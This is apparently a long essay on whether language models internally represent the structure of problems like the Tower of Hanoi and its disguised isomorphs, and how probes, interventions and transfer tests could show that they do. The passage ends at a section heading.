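# Internal representations of problem structure in language models, and transfer to equivalent problems

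## What it means for an internal state to share a problem's structure

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. To get from input words to output words, the network computes many intermediate numbers. Researchers search these numbers for traces of what the text describes, such as the position on a game board or the mood of a reviewer, and sometimes find them. How much such a finding matters depends on whether a solver that internally represents the structure of one problem can also handle other problems that have the same structure but are worded differently. Psychologists claimed this about people long before anyone claimed it about language models. The claim applies to structured domains, which have definite states, moves and rules. These include chess and block-stacking puzzles, but not writing a letter of condolence.

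*Systematicity*, a 1997 paper by Phillips and Halford, reports a failure that shows why the claim that an internal state shares a problem's structure needs care. The paper used a network of fifteen units, far simpler than a language model. Given the name of a corner of a square and a signal to move either sideways or vertically, the network had to name the corner where the move ended. It learned the answers to all eight such questions. Phillips and Halford then reset the three connections that led from one of the names into the network, which amounts to giving that corner a new name, and froze everything else. They retrained the network on seven of the questions and held back one about the renamed corner. The network could have worked out the eighth answer from those seven, because they included the other question about that corner, and only one corner has a given neighbour in a given direction.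 The network learned all seven answers in four of ten runs, but got the eighth wrong in all four.

Everything else the network had learned about the square was intact. Even the three old values would have solved the new task, but many other values fit the seven answers equally well, and training can stop at any of them. Because the network is a toy, its failure is little evidence of what present language models can do. It does show that having a structure is different from attaching new names to it, a difference the claim tends to obscure.

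### The same puzzle twice

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A state is a full description of the puzzle at one moment, and a move is a legal step from one state to another. With two disks, a state can be written as two numbers, the small disk's peg followed by the large disk's peg, so (2,1) means the small disk is on peg 2 and the large disk is on peg 1. This notation comes from *When does Changing Representation Improve Problem-Solving Performance?* by Holte, Zimmer and MacDonald. Each disk can be on any of the three pegs, so there are nine states.

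The puzzle has 12 two-way moves between states. The small disk can always move to either of the other pegs, because nothing ever lies on top of it and it may rest on anything. That gives three links for each position of the large disk, or nine in all. The large disk can move only when the small disk is on the peg not involved in the move, since otherwise the small disk would be on top of it or on the peg where it has to land. That adds one link for each position of the small disk, or three more. The total agrees with the general formula that Holte and colleagues give for N disks, 3(3^N − 1)/2.

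Another puzzle uses balloons instead of pegs and disks. A red balloon and a blue balloon can each be tiny, medium or huge. The red balloon can change to any size at any time. The blue balloon can change from one size to another only while the red balloon is the third size. Both start tiny, and the solver has to make both huge.

This is the two-disk Tower of Hanoi again. The red balloon plays the small disk, the blue balloon plays the large disk, and tiny, medium and huge play pegs 1, 2 and 3. Five of the nine pairs of states look like this:

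| Disks (small, large) | Balloons (red, blue) | Where the large disk can go | What the blue balloon can become |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1) | tiny, tiny | nowhere | nothing else |
| (2,1) | medium, tiny | peg 3 | huge |
| (3,1) | huge, tiny | peg 2 | medium |
| (2,3) | medium, huge | peg 1 | tiny |
| (3,3) | huge, huge | nowhere | nothing else |

The shortest solution for the disks is to move the small disk to peg 2, the large disk to peg 3, and then the small disk to peg 3. The matching turns these moves into red to medium, blue to huge, and red to huge, and every step is legal.

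A matching of this kind is an isomorphism, which Brancaccio and Stefanutti (2024) define exactly in *Homomorphisms between problem spaces*. In the definition below, (a, m, b) means that move m takes state a to state b. An isomorphism consists of two one-to-one mappings, φ from the states of one puzzle onto the states of the other and γ from moves onto moves, such that (a, m, b) holds in the first puzzle exactly when (φ(a), γ(m), φ(b)) holds in the second. The mapping γ must also turn a sequence of moves into the sequence of their counterparts, in the same order. A solution of one puzzle, translated move by move, therefore solves the other.

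Of the 362,880 ways to pair the nine states of one problem with the nine states of the other, only six preserve all 12 moves, one for each way of assigning the three sizes to the three pegs. If the roles of the two balloons are swapped, the pairing no longer preserves every move.

Two problems in this relation are isomorphs when they differ in their words or objects. The simplest isomorph is a renaming, which replaces each term with another, one for one, and leaves the rules otherwise unchanged. For example, the pegs might become "florps" and the disks "quills". The balloon puzzle also changes how the rules are stated. Its rule about the blue balloon matches no single sentence in the usual Tower of Hanoi rules, which mention stacking but not a third peg, so a solver has to work out that the balloon rule and the stacking rule permit the same moves. Renamings are therefore likely to be the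 easier test, and a solver that passes them may still fail on isomorphs whose rules are stated differently.

### Forgetting the small disk

Suppose a solver ignores the small disk and records only where the large one is. The states (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1) all become "1", and the nine states collapse to three. The nine links for moves of the small disk disappear because they now lead from a state to itself. The three links for moves of the large disk remain and join the three states in a triangle, which is the one-disk Tower of Hanoi. This is a homomorphism, a many-to-one mapping from a problem to a simpler one that preserves the effect of moves but drops detail. Holte and colleagues count four homomorphisms from the two-disk puzzle onto the one-disk puzzle, including the one that ignores the large disk instead.

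The table above shows that the mapping loses information about which moves are legal. In the simplified puzzle, a lone disk on peg 1 can go to peg 2 or peg 3. Three states of the full puzzle map to that state. The large disk cannot move from (1,1), can go only to peg 3 from (2,1), and can go only to peg 2 from (3,1). Every legal move of the large disk in the full puzzle is therefore legal in the simplified one, but a move that is legal in the simplified puzzle is not legal from every corresponding full state.

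Brancaccio and Stefanutti call this one-way relation a weak homomorphism, and forgetting the small disk is an example. A strong homomorphism also requires that whenever the simple puzzle has a move, every full state that simplifies to the move's starting state has a matching move. They think that people rarely represent a large puzzle exactly and more likely work with some simplification of it. They show that forgetting the smallest disk reduces the four-disk puzzle from 81 states to 27, and forgetting the next smallest reduces it to 9.

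A solution to a simplified puzzle can guide the search for a full solution, provided that the solver puts the missing detail back. In an example from Holte and colleagues, the solver must get from (1,1) to (3,3). It starts with the simplified puzzle, where the answer is a single move from 1 to 3. To make that move in the full puzzle, it must first reach a state in which the large disk is still on peg 1 and is free to go to peg 3. It does this by moving the small disk to peg 2. It then moves the large disk to peg 3, followed by the small disk, which gives the shortest solution. If the solver instead applied the simplified answer directly and tried to move the large disk first, it would break the rules.

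A valid simplification can also make a problem harder to solve or lead to longer solutions. Holte and colleagues compared the mapping that forgets the small disk with the one that forgets the large disk, over all puzzles that start with every disk on peg 1. They counted the links a search crossed before it found a solution. With two disks, a search without any simplification crossed 10.8 links on average. Forgetting the small disk reduced this to 8.7, while forgetting the large disk raised it to 12.8. With five disks, both mappings reduced the average, from 361.9 links to 142.0 and 328.0 respectively, but solutions found by forgetting the large disk averaged 29.9 states when 21.7 would have been enough. Both mappings preserve the effect of moves, but they differ in how much repair the simple solution needs afterwards, so knowing that a solver holds a homomorphic image of a problem isn't enough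 to tell whether the image helps.

### Where the structure would sit in a language model

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network updates these lists, mixing in information from other tokens, and the final list determines the probability of each possible next token. The numbers computed between input and output are called the hidden state. None of them is labeled with a fact such as "large disk on peg 1". If the hidden state contains this information, it is spread across many numbers, and researchers have to find a way to read it.

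Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define what it would take for a neural network of any kind to contain a model of something. Applied to the puzzle, the definition runs as follows. Let w be a state of the puzzle, let α(w) be its description in words, and let f₁ be the part of the network that turns the words into a hidden state. Let φ be a simple function that keeps some aspect of the puzzle, for instance the peg of the large disk. The hidden state contains a model of that aspect if some simple function g recovers it, so that

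g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

for every state w. If φ keeps everything, the network has a full copy of the state; if φ forgets the small disk, it has only the simplified picture. The function g has to be simple, because a sufficiently elaborate g could work out the answer by itself and would tell us nothing about the network. In practice g is a probe, a simple function that researchers train to read a fact about the problem from the hidden state.

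Li and colleagues limit their definition to states and leave the effect of actions to later work. This restriction matters a good deal for transfer, because a hidden state might record (2,1) perfectly and contain nothing about what can happen next. Without the 12 links between them, the nine positions are just labels, and all 362,880 ways of pairing one puzzle's positions with the other's match equally well. The balloons and the disks are the same puzzle because their moves form the same pattern, so an internal state shares the puzzle's structure in the full sense only if the network also represents, somewhere, which moves lead where.

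The definition also doesn't require a network to use the same representation for equivalent problems. A network could have one good representation of the puzzle for texts about disks and a separate, unconnected one for texts about balloons, and each would satisfy the definition on its own texts. Learning something new about the disk version would then not help the network with the balloon version.

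### The claim and its origin

The claim is that a solver with an explicit representation of a problem's structure can solve isomorphs of that problem and use a homomorphic image of it as a simplified guide.

The idea that thinking works through such representations goes back at least to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the world in its head and tries out actions on it before acting. He defined a model as a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations the way tides do. The similarity needs to hold only in the respects under consideration, and Craik expected every working model to break down somewhere, so the definition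 allows homomorphisms as well as isomorphisms. He divided reasoning into three processes: translating an external event into symbols, inferring other symbols from them, and translating those back into external events.

Craik was writing about prediction. Extending his idea to transfer, which is better performance on one problem because of what the solver learned on another, takes an extra step. He observed that quite different natural processes can unfold in similar ways, such as a pool emptying and a charged cat's fur losing its electricity. If one mechanism can model the pool, it seems that the same mechanism with different labels should model the fur. According to *What are mental models?*, he thought that human reasoning rested on verbal rules, so models were only part of his account of it.

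Phillips and Halford used transfer to test whether people represent a task's structure. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had started a dispute in 1988 about whether human abilities come grouped by structure. For example, anyone who can infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" can surely also infer that Mary went. Critics replied that people do much worse on some logical inferences when the content is abstract, even though the logical form is the same. Phillips and Halford answered with experiments that used meaningless materials. People worked through a series of tasks that all had the structure of the square described earlier, each with new nonsense strings and shapes. On the first pass through the fourth task, 12 participants made an average of 2.00 errors over eight questions. This is about as well as reasoning allows,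 because nobody can deduce the first two answers. Someone who had noticed only surface regularities, such as that a string never leads to itself, would make 3.34 errors on average. Since only the structure carried over from one task to the next, Phillips and Halford concluded that people must represent it.

Phillips and Halford argue that if a solver transfers to new materials and only the structure stayed the same, the solver must have the structure. The claim at issue here is the converse, that a solver with the structure will transfer. That claim can be false even if Phillips and Halford are right, so a failure to transfer does not by itself show that the structure is missing.

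Phillips and Halford also described a network that would match the human results. It stores the square as a table of relations and answers a question in three operations: it looks up which corner the string stands for, finds the neighbouring corner, and looks up that corner's string. But they stipulated the table that links strings to corners, including the entry for a string that had not yet appeared, rather than having the network work it out. They say they were not offering a complete model of the experiments. Their proposal shows that a solver with the structure and a finished translation can answer the questions. It doesn't explain how a solver gets the translation, which is where the fifteen-unit network had failed.

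A year later, in *A comparison of learning transfer in networks and humans*, Phillips (1998) asked how many of the eight answers in a new task a network could possibly get right without training on them, given various improvements. Sharing connections between tasks left the limit at zero. Reducing the internal states to the four that the task needs raised it to four. Letting information flow both ways between names and corners raised it to five, and a learning rule that enforces one name per corner raised it to six, the human level. These are theoretical limits, not measured scores. Only the increase from zero to four came from a better representation of the task. The remaining gains came from changes in how the network moves information around, which Phillips calls control.

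### Four steps between a structure and a solved isomorph

Whether the claim holds depends heavily on what "explicit" means. If it means that the process that chooses the next move can use the structure under any names, the claim is close to true by definition, because the premise already includes the hard part. If it means that an outside observer can recover the structure from the hidden state, the claim is a real conjecture and may well be false, since a network can contain information that its later computations ignore. Structure that a probe can read but that the model does not use for the task is an inert representation.

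Using a known structure to solve an isomorphic problem takes four steps: encoding the new problem in that structure, holding the structure, operating on it, and expressing the result in the new problem's terms. Craik's three processes cover all of these except holding. A machine made of gears needs no separate process for holding, because its gears stay in place. A person with limited memory has to actively maintain the structure, and so does a language model that produces its answer one token at a time. The four steps are meant to help locate failures, and brains or networks need not have four matching parts.

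Encoding the balloon puzzle means working out that the red balloon corresponds to the small disk and that sizes correspond to pegs. A solver that knows the Tower of Hanoi perfectly can still get the balloons backwards. It then treats blue as the balloon that is free to move and begins with "blue to medium", which is illegal because red and blue are both tiny. Or it may see no connection and treat the balloons as a new puzzle. In either case, its knowledge of the Tower of Hanoi doesn't help.

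Holding means keeping the assignment of roles and the current state available throughout the solution. If the solver changes red to medium and then loses track of the change, blue appears to be stuck. This weakness is harder to detect in short puzzles. Suppose a solver's grasp of the rules stays the same, but it has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the state straight on each move, and its slips are independent. It will get through the three moves of the two-disk puzzle 97 per cent of the time, but through the seven-disk puzzle, which takes at least 127 moves, only about 28 per cent of the time.

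Operating means choosing moves. A solver may know every state and link and still search badly. For example, sending the small disk straight to peg 3 is legal and looks like progress, but it blocks the large disk from going there. A solver using a homomorphic image can also go wrong at this step, by following the simple plan and forgetting to restore the missing detail.

Expressing means turning "small disk to peg 2" back into "red to medium". The solver needs the same table of roles as for encoding, but reads it in the opposite direction. Phillips's analysis gives a reason to treat the two directions separately, because in a network whose connections run only from input to output, learning which corner a name stands for does not help the network learn to produce that name as an answer.

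A wrong answer seldom reveals which step went wrong. Suppose a solver opens the balloon puzzle with "red to huge". It may have represented the puzzle's structure correctly and still made this move, either because it searched carelessly or because it found the right move, small disk to peg 2, and mistranslated peg 2 as "huge". Or it may have no representation of the structure and be guessing.

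## What evidence would show that a model has and uses such a representation

A wrong answer rarely shows which step failed, so researchers look in the hidden state for a match with the puzzle, but a match is easy to find. Suppose a network reads descriptions of the two-disk Tower of Hanoi and produces a different hidden state for each of the nine positions. Anyone can then write a nine-row table that pairs each hidden state with its position. This works for any nine distinct hidden states, including those from a network with random connections that has learned nothing.

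Adding the moves doesn't help, because the same table carries over the 12 links if we count two hidden states as linked whenever the positions beside them in the table are linked. The nine hidden states then have exactly the structure of the Tower of Hanoi, but any nine objects could be given that structure in the same way. The mathematician Max Newman made this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world and not the nature of the things in it. Newman replied that if the claim is merely that some relation with the right structure holds among the things, it is true of any collection with enough members, so it tells us only how many things there are.

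As Williams notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), philosophers have worried at least since Newman that structural matches are too easy to find. A claim about structure avoids this objection if it specifies the relation in advance. An example is "The network passes from this hidden state to that one when it reads 'small disk to peg 2'." This claim could be false of the network, and it is certainly false of unrelated objects such as teaspoons.

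### Any network, any algorithm

A stronger test is to change the model's hidden state and check whether the output changes accordingly. This is the idea behind causal abstraction. On this view, a network implements an algorithm if researchers can map its hidden states to the algorithm's intermediate results so that corresponding changes to either have the same effect on the answer. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose this as an account of how any system, including a brain, carries out a computation. Whether a system meets their definition depends heavily on which kinds of mapping are allowed.

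Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the mapping, almost any network implements any algorithm for its task. Their theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which is true of text.
- Every layer keeps different inputs apart, so the network loses no information about the input on the way.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that would make the rest of the network give it.
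- The network has room for the algorithm's intermediate results in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof works because an unlimited mapping can compute the algorithm itself. The network only has to give each input a distinct hidden state and have some hidden state that leads to each answer. The mapping can then identify the input from its hidden state and compute the algorithm's intermediate result for that input. When a researcher swaps in a different intermediate result, the mapping computes the answer the algorithm would now give and selects a hidden state that produces it.

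Experiments by the same team found an algorithm in networks that can't do the task, which the fifth condition would seem to rule out. They used Pythia, a family of small language models from 2023, and sentences of the form "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate result, which is whether the giver is the first or the second person named. A flexible mapping matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random connections and no training. It could also match the algorithm, less accurately, to the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task.

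An existence proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a mapping that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names. A researcher who tested it only on the training names would have concluded that the network implemented the algorithm.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate and stretch the hidden state but can't act as a lookup table. The theorem then no longer applies, but the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues point to evidence that some information is stored in other forms, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Geiger and colleagues partly address this concern. As of 2025, they knew of no case in a large pretrained language model where a non-linear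 code carried a variable that the model was shown to use, though they allow that some features need several dimensions. A linear reader is therefore a reasonable first choice for the Tower of Hanoi, but its failure would not show that the structure is absent.

### Test 1: a probe reads the state better than a probe on the raw input

The definition by Li and colleagues requires the probe g to be simple. It also requires φ, the function that maps the world to its homomorphic image, to be simple or at least something a person could describe. Otherwise a researcher could pick any g and call its output a world model.

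A simple g can still succeed for an uninteresting reason. If the text says "the small disk is on peg 2", a probe on the words alone finds the disk, and the network deserves no credit. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function h on the input x gives the same reading, that is, only if no such h satisfies

h(x) = g(f₁(x))

for all inputs, where f₁ is again the part of the network that produces the hidden state. So the test compares two probes of the same kind, one on the hidden state and one on the raw input.

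Suppose the text says only that the small disk started on peg 1 and then moved clockwise, one peg at a time, for a given number of steps. The disk is on peg 1 after zero steps and again after three. A linear probe on the number of steps can't predict the right peg for every count, because each peg's score is a linear function of the count, so if peg 1 scores highest at zero and three, it also scores highest at one and two. If a linear probe on the hidden state predicts the right peg, the model has converted the count into a position by that point.

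That something need not come from training, because a large random network also turns the count into many new quantities, which a linear probe might combine into the right answer. Li and colleagues suggest a second control, based on Hewitt and Liang's work on probes, in which researchers replace f₁ with a random function and test whether a probe can do as well.

The comparison with the input also matters outside puzzles. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of geography, so Li and colleagues say more work is needed to show that language models learned the maps researchers have read from their hidden states. They also call a world model "emergent" only if no simple function could read it from the output, because a network whose task is to print the position after every move would be expected to have that position in its hidden state.

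Passing this test shows that the hidden state contains the position in a convenient form, but the representation may still be inert.

### Test 2: the decoded state changes as the rules require

Since the conditions of Li and colleagues cover only states, the moves need an extra one. Let h be the hidden state before the text reports move a, h′ the hidden state after it, and T the rule of the puzzle that gives the next position. The decoded states should satisfy

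g(h′) = T(g(h), a).

If the probe reads (1,1) and the next words are "small disk to peg 2", the probe should then read (2,1).

The equation holds whenever the probe is right at every point in the text, even if the network works out each position afresh from the whole text and never updates a stored state. The informative cases are therefore those where the probe's first reading is wrong. Suppose the true position is (3,1), the probe reads (2,1), and the text then reports that the large disk moved to peg 2. If the later reading is what that move would produce from (2,1), the network is probably updating a stored state. If the later reading matches the true position, the network probably went back to the text. A natural control is to apply the wrong rule, for example T with the roles of the two disks swapped, and check that the agreement disappears.

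*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests the same property without a probe, by looking at which continuations a model accepts. The method applies to deterministic finite automata, which are systems, such as the Tower of Hanoi, with a finite number of states and exactly one result for each move from each state.

Checking whether a model's next move is legal can miss large gaps in its representation of a problem. In the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, let (1,2,1) mean that the small disk is on peg 1, the middle disk on peg 2 and the large disk on peg 1. The legal moves from (1,2,1), (1,2,2) and (1,2,3) are the same: the small disk can move to peg 2 or peg 3, and the middle disk can move to peg 3. A model that didn't track the large disk at all could therefore pass the check in all three positions. Testing two-move sequences would reveal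 the gap, because moving the small disk to peg 2 and then the large disk to peg 3 is legal only from (1,2,1).

The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that, for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and not from the other. That sequence can be long, as in a game Vafa and colleagues describe, in which players drop disks into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random still makes a legal next move in more than 99 per cent of states.

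They therefore compare whole continuations. The boundary between two states consists of the shortest sequences that are legal from the first and illegal from the second. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and measures recall and precision. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model gets right, by accepting a sequence after the first history and rejecting it after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that actually separates the states. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. These have no true boundary, so any difference the model makes between them is an error, and a model that makes none scores 1.

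The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues turned routes into lists of directions and trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch to predict the next direction. They trained one network on shortest routes, one on shortest routes through maps with randomly altered distances, and one on random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
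| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three trained networks score very well on the older measures. The one trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of start and destination. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, it usually treated them as leading to different places. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted the directions from the random-walk network. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. When they took correct directions and added errors at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map was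 much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors don't explain the distortions in the network's map.

They then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. Without detours, 99 per cent of the shortest-route network's journeys were valid. This fell to 69 per cent when the chance of a detour at each turn was 1 per cent, to 8 per cent when it was 10 per cent, and to zero when it was 50 per cent. For the random-walk network, 97 per cent of journeys were still valid at a 50 per cent chance, and 74 per cent at a 75 per cent chance.

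The network trained on shortest routes had never seen a driver recover from a wrong turn. A usable map would have let it recover anyway, so its failure is good evidence that it had none. Its low recall is weaker evidence, because training only on shortest routes can teach a network to reject legal turns that waste time. The comparison with the network trained on random walks is also confounded, because that network had about 17 times as many parameters and about 39 times as much training text. The random-walk network failed the compression test half the time but handled detours well, so a poor compression score doesn't always mean that a model will fail in practice.

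These networks date from 2024 and were trained only on directions. In the same work, GPT-4, a general language model from 2023, solved every seating puzzle for three people when the clues allowed only one answer, but scored only 0.21 on compression. Far stronger models have appeared since, and neither result shows what they can do. A mistake late in a long continuation can also look like a missing distinction, so the tests are hardest to interpret when solutions are long.

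Li and colleagues object to using behavior alone as evidence. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of all possible games, and they think it would be unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. The program would still pass both the compression and distinction tests. These tests can therefore identify a model whose behavior doesn't fit the puzzle, but a perfect score doesn't show what the model represents internally.

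### Test 3: interventions change the output as predicted

To find out whether a network uses a representation, researchers change the representation and check how the output changes. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 network that predicted the next character of product reviews, in which a single number tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When researchers fixed the number at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. Li and colleagues count this as a causal world model, though an incomplete one, since the reviewer's mood doesn't determine the next character.

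For the puzzle, a researcher could run the network on a text that ends in (2,1) and another that ends in (3,1), then copy the part of its internal activity that seems to hold the small disk's position from the second run into the first. Before the swap, the network's answer should be that the large disk can move only to peg 3. Afterwards, the answer should be peg 2. The prediction needs to be this specific because almost any damage to the network would change the answer. One control is to copy a randomly chosen part of the same size. Another is to repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the part to copy, in an untrained network. If it also works there, the result comes from the search and not from anything the network learned.

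Researchers often use training to find which part of the hidden state to copy. In distributed alignment search, they train a mapping, usually a rotation of the hidden state, until swaps change the output as they would in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were both "same" or both "different". After a rotation, part of its hidden state behaved like the step "are the first two the same?", although no group of individual units did.

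Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (2026) that even rotations can mislead. They imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone then adds one unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model writes, but a rotation can still make it look as though the model chooses the verb by gender.

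Let u be the value of the idle unit, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let v be the model's value for number, say −½ for singular and +½ for plural. The rotation replaces u and v with z = (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, and the swap changes only z. Two sentences with singular subjects, one about a man and one about a woman, have the same v, but their values of u differ by 2, so their values of z differ by √2. Copying z from the woman's sentence into the man's raises both u and v by 1. This moves v from −½ to +½, and the model writes "are". The swap has let a difference in gender, which the model never uses, change the value for number, which it does use.

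Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. Using linear mappings, they found such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a representation must pass the intervention test to count as faithful to what the model does, but that passing isn't enough. Researchers could be misled in the same way by a network that read the Tower of Hanoi, if one direction recorded the small disk's position and an unrelated direction pushed the answer towards peg 2. It would help to identify these two directions separately and check whether the network connects them when it runs without intervention.

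### When a correspondence is exploited

Philosophers have debated a similar distinction between having a structure and using it. Most who think internal structures can represent things by resembling them agree that the system must also exploit the resemblance. Some say this requires the system to interpret the structure, while others say it requires the structure to guide action.

Williams asks two questions. The first is whether later processing is sensitive to the internal relation. If neurons differed slightly in color, and their shades happened to match the layout of a person's neighborhood, the shades wouldn't represent the neighborhood, because nothing in the brain responds to them. The second is whether the system succeeds at its task because the internal relation matches what it is supposed to represent. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids,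 and the brain might well respond to those distances, but the asteroids have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies.

The second question is difficult for a system that only reads and writes text. Language models have similar hidden states for the names of similar colors. Williams points out that the way people use color words has much the same structure as color itself, so a model might succeed because its states match the usage, and match the colors only as a side effect. Which match explains its success depends on what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital and few people noticed, "Warsaw" would be the wrong answer to a question about the capital but still the best prediction of the next word. Williams looks to the model's training to determine what counts as success. Training on raw text rewards likely words, but later training on human ratings can reward correct ones.

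Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for representation. The internal state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The first two correspond roughly to the probe and the intervention. Whether a state meets the third can depend on how one describes the task. Suppose a network follows the Tower of Hanoi perfectly except that in one position it treats the small disk as if it were on another peg. A slightly different puzzle, with that exception written into its rules, describes the network better, and by those rules the network makes no mistake. To say that it misrepresents the position, one has to prefer the simpler and less accurate description. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler description may predict more, or that the wider system may treat the odd answer as an error and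 correct it.

For puzzles, it matters less whether a model's states correspond to physical disks, because a written record of moves follows the rules as strictly as the disks do. Williams's rival explanation still applies in another form. A model may succeed because its states match how people write about the Tower of Hanoi, including the many solutions online, rather than the pattern of moves. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by changing the puzzle's wording while keeping the moves the same.

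### Test 4: a probe or intervention built on one version works on an isomorph

A researcher trains a probe on texts about disks and then applies it, unchanged, to texts about balloons. If the probe decodes "red medium, blue tiny" as (2,1), the network uses a common code to represent both kinds of description. An intervention can also test whether that code affects the network's behavior. If the change that moves the small disk to peg 3 also makes the network treat the red balloon as huge, the network uses the common code and doesn't merely contain it. This evidence bears most directly on encoding, one of the four steps of transfer.

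If researchers retrained the probe on balloons, a network with two separate representations would also pass. Six matchings between sizes and pegs preserve all the moves, and the network could use any of them, so tiny might correspond to peg 3 rather than peg 1. Researchers can fairly accept any of the six, provided that the same one holds for every position and the estimate of chance accounts for the six tries. A matching that swaps the two balloons' roles makes a good control. So does a version with different adjectives, because a network might link "tiny, medium, huge" to "1, 2, 3" only because both are in ascending order.

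This test is also a useful check on the earlier ones. In the experiment by Sutter and colleagues, the flexible mapping failed on new names, so even this mild renaming was enough to reveal that its near-perfect score came from the mapping. A failure could mean that the network has no common code, or that it stores the balloon positions in the same arrangement but in a different direction, which the old probe doesn't measure. Fitting a rotation on a few balloon positions and testing it on the rest could distinguish these explanations. With only nine positions, few would be left for testing, so a larger puzzle would be better.

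Even if a test shows that the network represents positions the same way in both versions, the network may not be able to choose good moves in the new version or express them in the new words.

### Test 5: training on one version improves the other

A researcher can measure transfer itself by testing a model on the balloon puzzle, training it further on disks, and then testing it on the balloon puzzle again. Phillips and Halford ran this kind of test on people, using nonsense strings. In variants for artificial networks, such as the inductive bias probe, researchers train a model on a new task about the same world.

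Improvement alone is weak evidence, because practice on any puzzle may teach a model to format its answers correctly or keep better track of what it has done. The control group should therefore be identical copies of the model, given the same amount of training on a puzzle with the same words but a different structure. For instance, the rules might let the large disk move only when the small disk is on top of it. If both groups improve equally on the balloon puzzle, the shared structure contributed nothing. Training a third group directly on the balloon puzzle shows how much improvement was possible.

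A model that already solves nearly every balloon puzzle has no room to improve, and one whose original training included the balloon version may have memorized it. Newly invented isomorphs of adjustable length avoid both problems, but once they are published, later models may be trained on them.

A clear advantage over the control group would show that the structure of the disk puzzle helped with the balloons, but not whether the model had become better at recognizing the structure, holding it, or searching it. A model could also have the structure and show no advantage, since the fifteen-unit network failed even though the rest of its knowledge of the square was intact.

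## Tower of Hanoi and its disguised versions, in people and in models

Psychologists gave people disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi decades before anyone gave the puzzle to a language model. John Hayes and Herbert Simon published the first of these experiments in 1974. Their isomorphs of the three-disk puzzle were stories about three monsters of different sizes, who had to rearrange a set of globes. In the "Monster Move" problems, the monsters pass globes to one another. In the "Monster Change" problems, each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, list the rules for one problem of each kind, and they line up with the disk puzzle like this:

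| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disks | Globes | Monsters |
| Pegs | Monsters | Globe sizes |
| Only one disk moves at a time | Only one globe passes at a time | Only one globe changes at a time |
| Only the top disk of a stack can move | A monster with two globes can pass on only the larger | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster can change its globe |
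| A disk can't go on top of a smaller disk | A globe can't go to a monster that holds a larger globe | A globe can't change to the size of a larger monster's globe |

Sizes are reversed in both stories, with the largest globe or monster corresponding to the smallest disk. The balloon puzzle described earlier is a two-disk variant of the Change problem.

All three versions have the same 27 states and the same links between them, so differences in difficulty can't come from the length of the shortest solution or the number of available moves. Yet people took about twice as long to solve Change problems as Move problems. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) tested a wider range of isomorphs and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original puzzle with disks and pegs. Lewis and Spoor (1993), in *Thinking With a Mouse*, give Hayes and Simon's 1977 averages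 as less than two minutes for the disks and about thirty minutes for the Change problem.

### Why a disguise makes the puzzle harder

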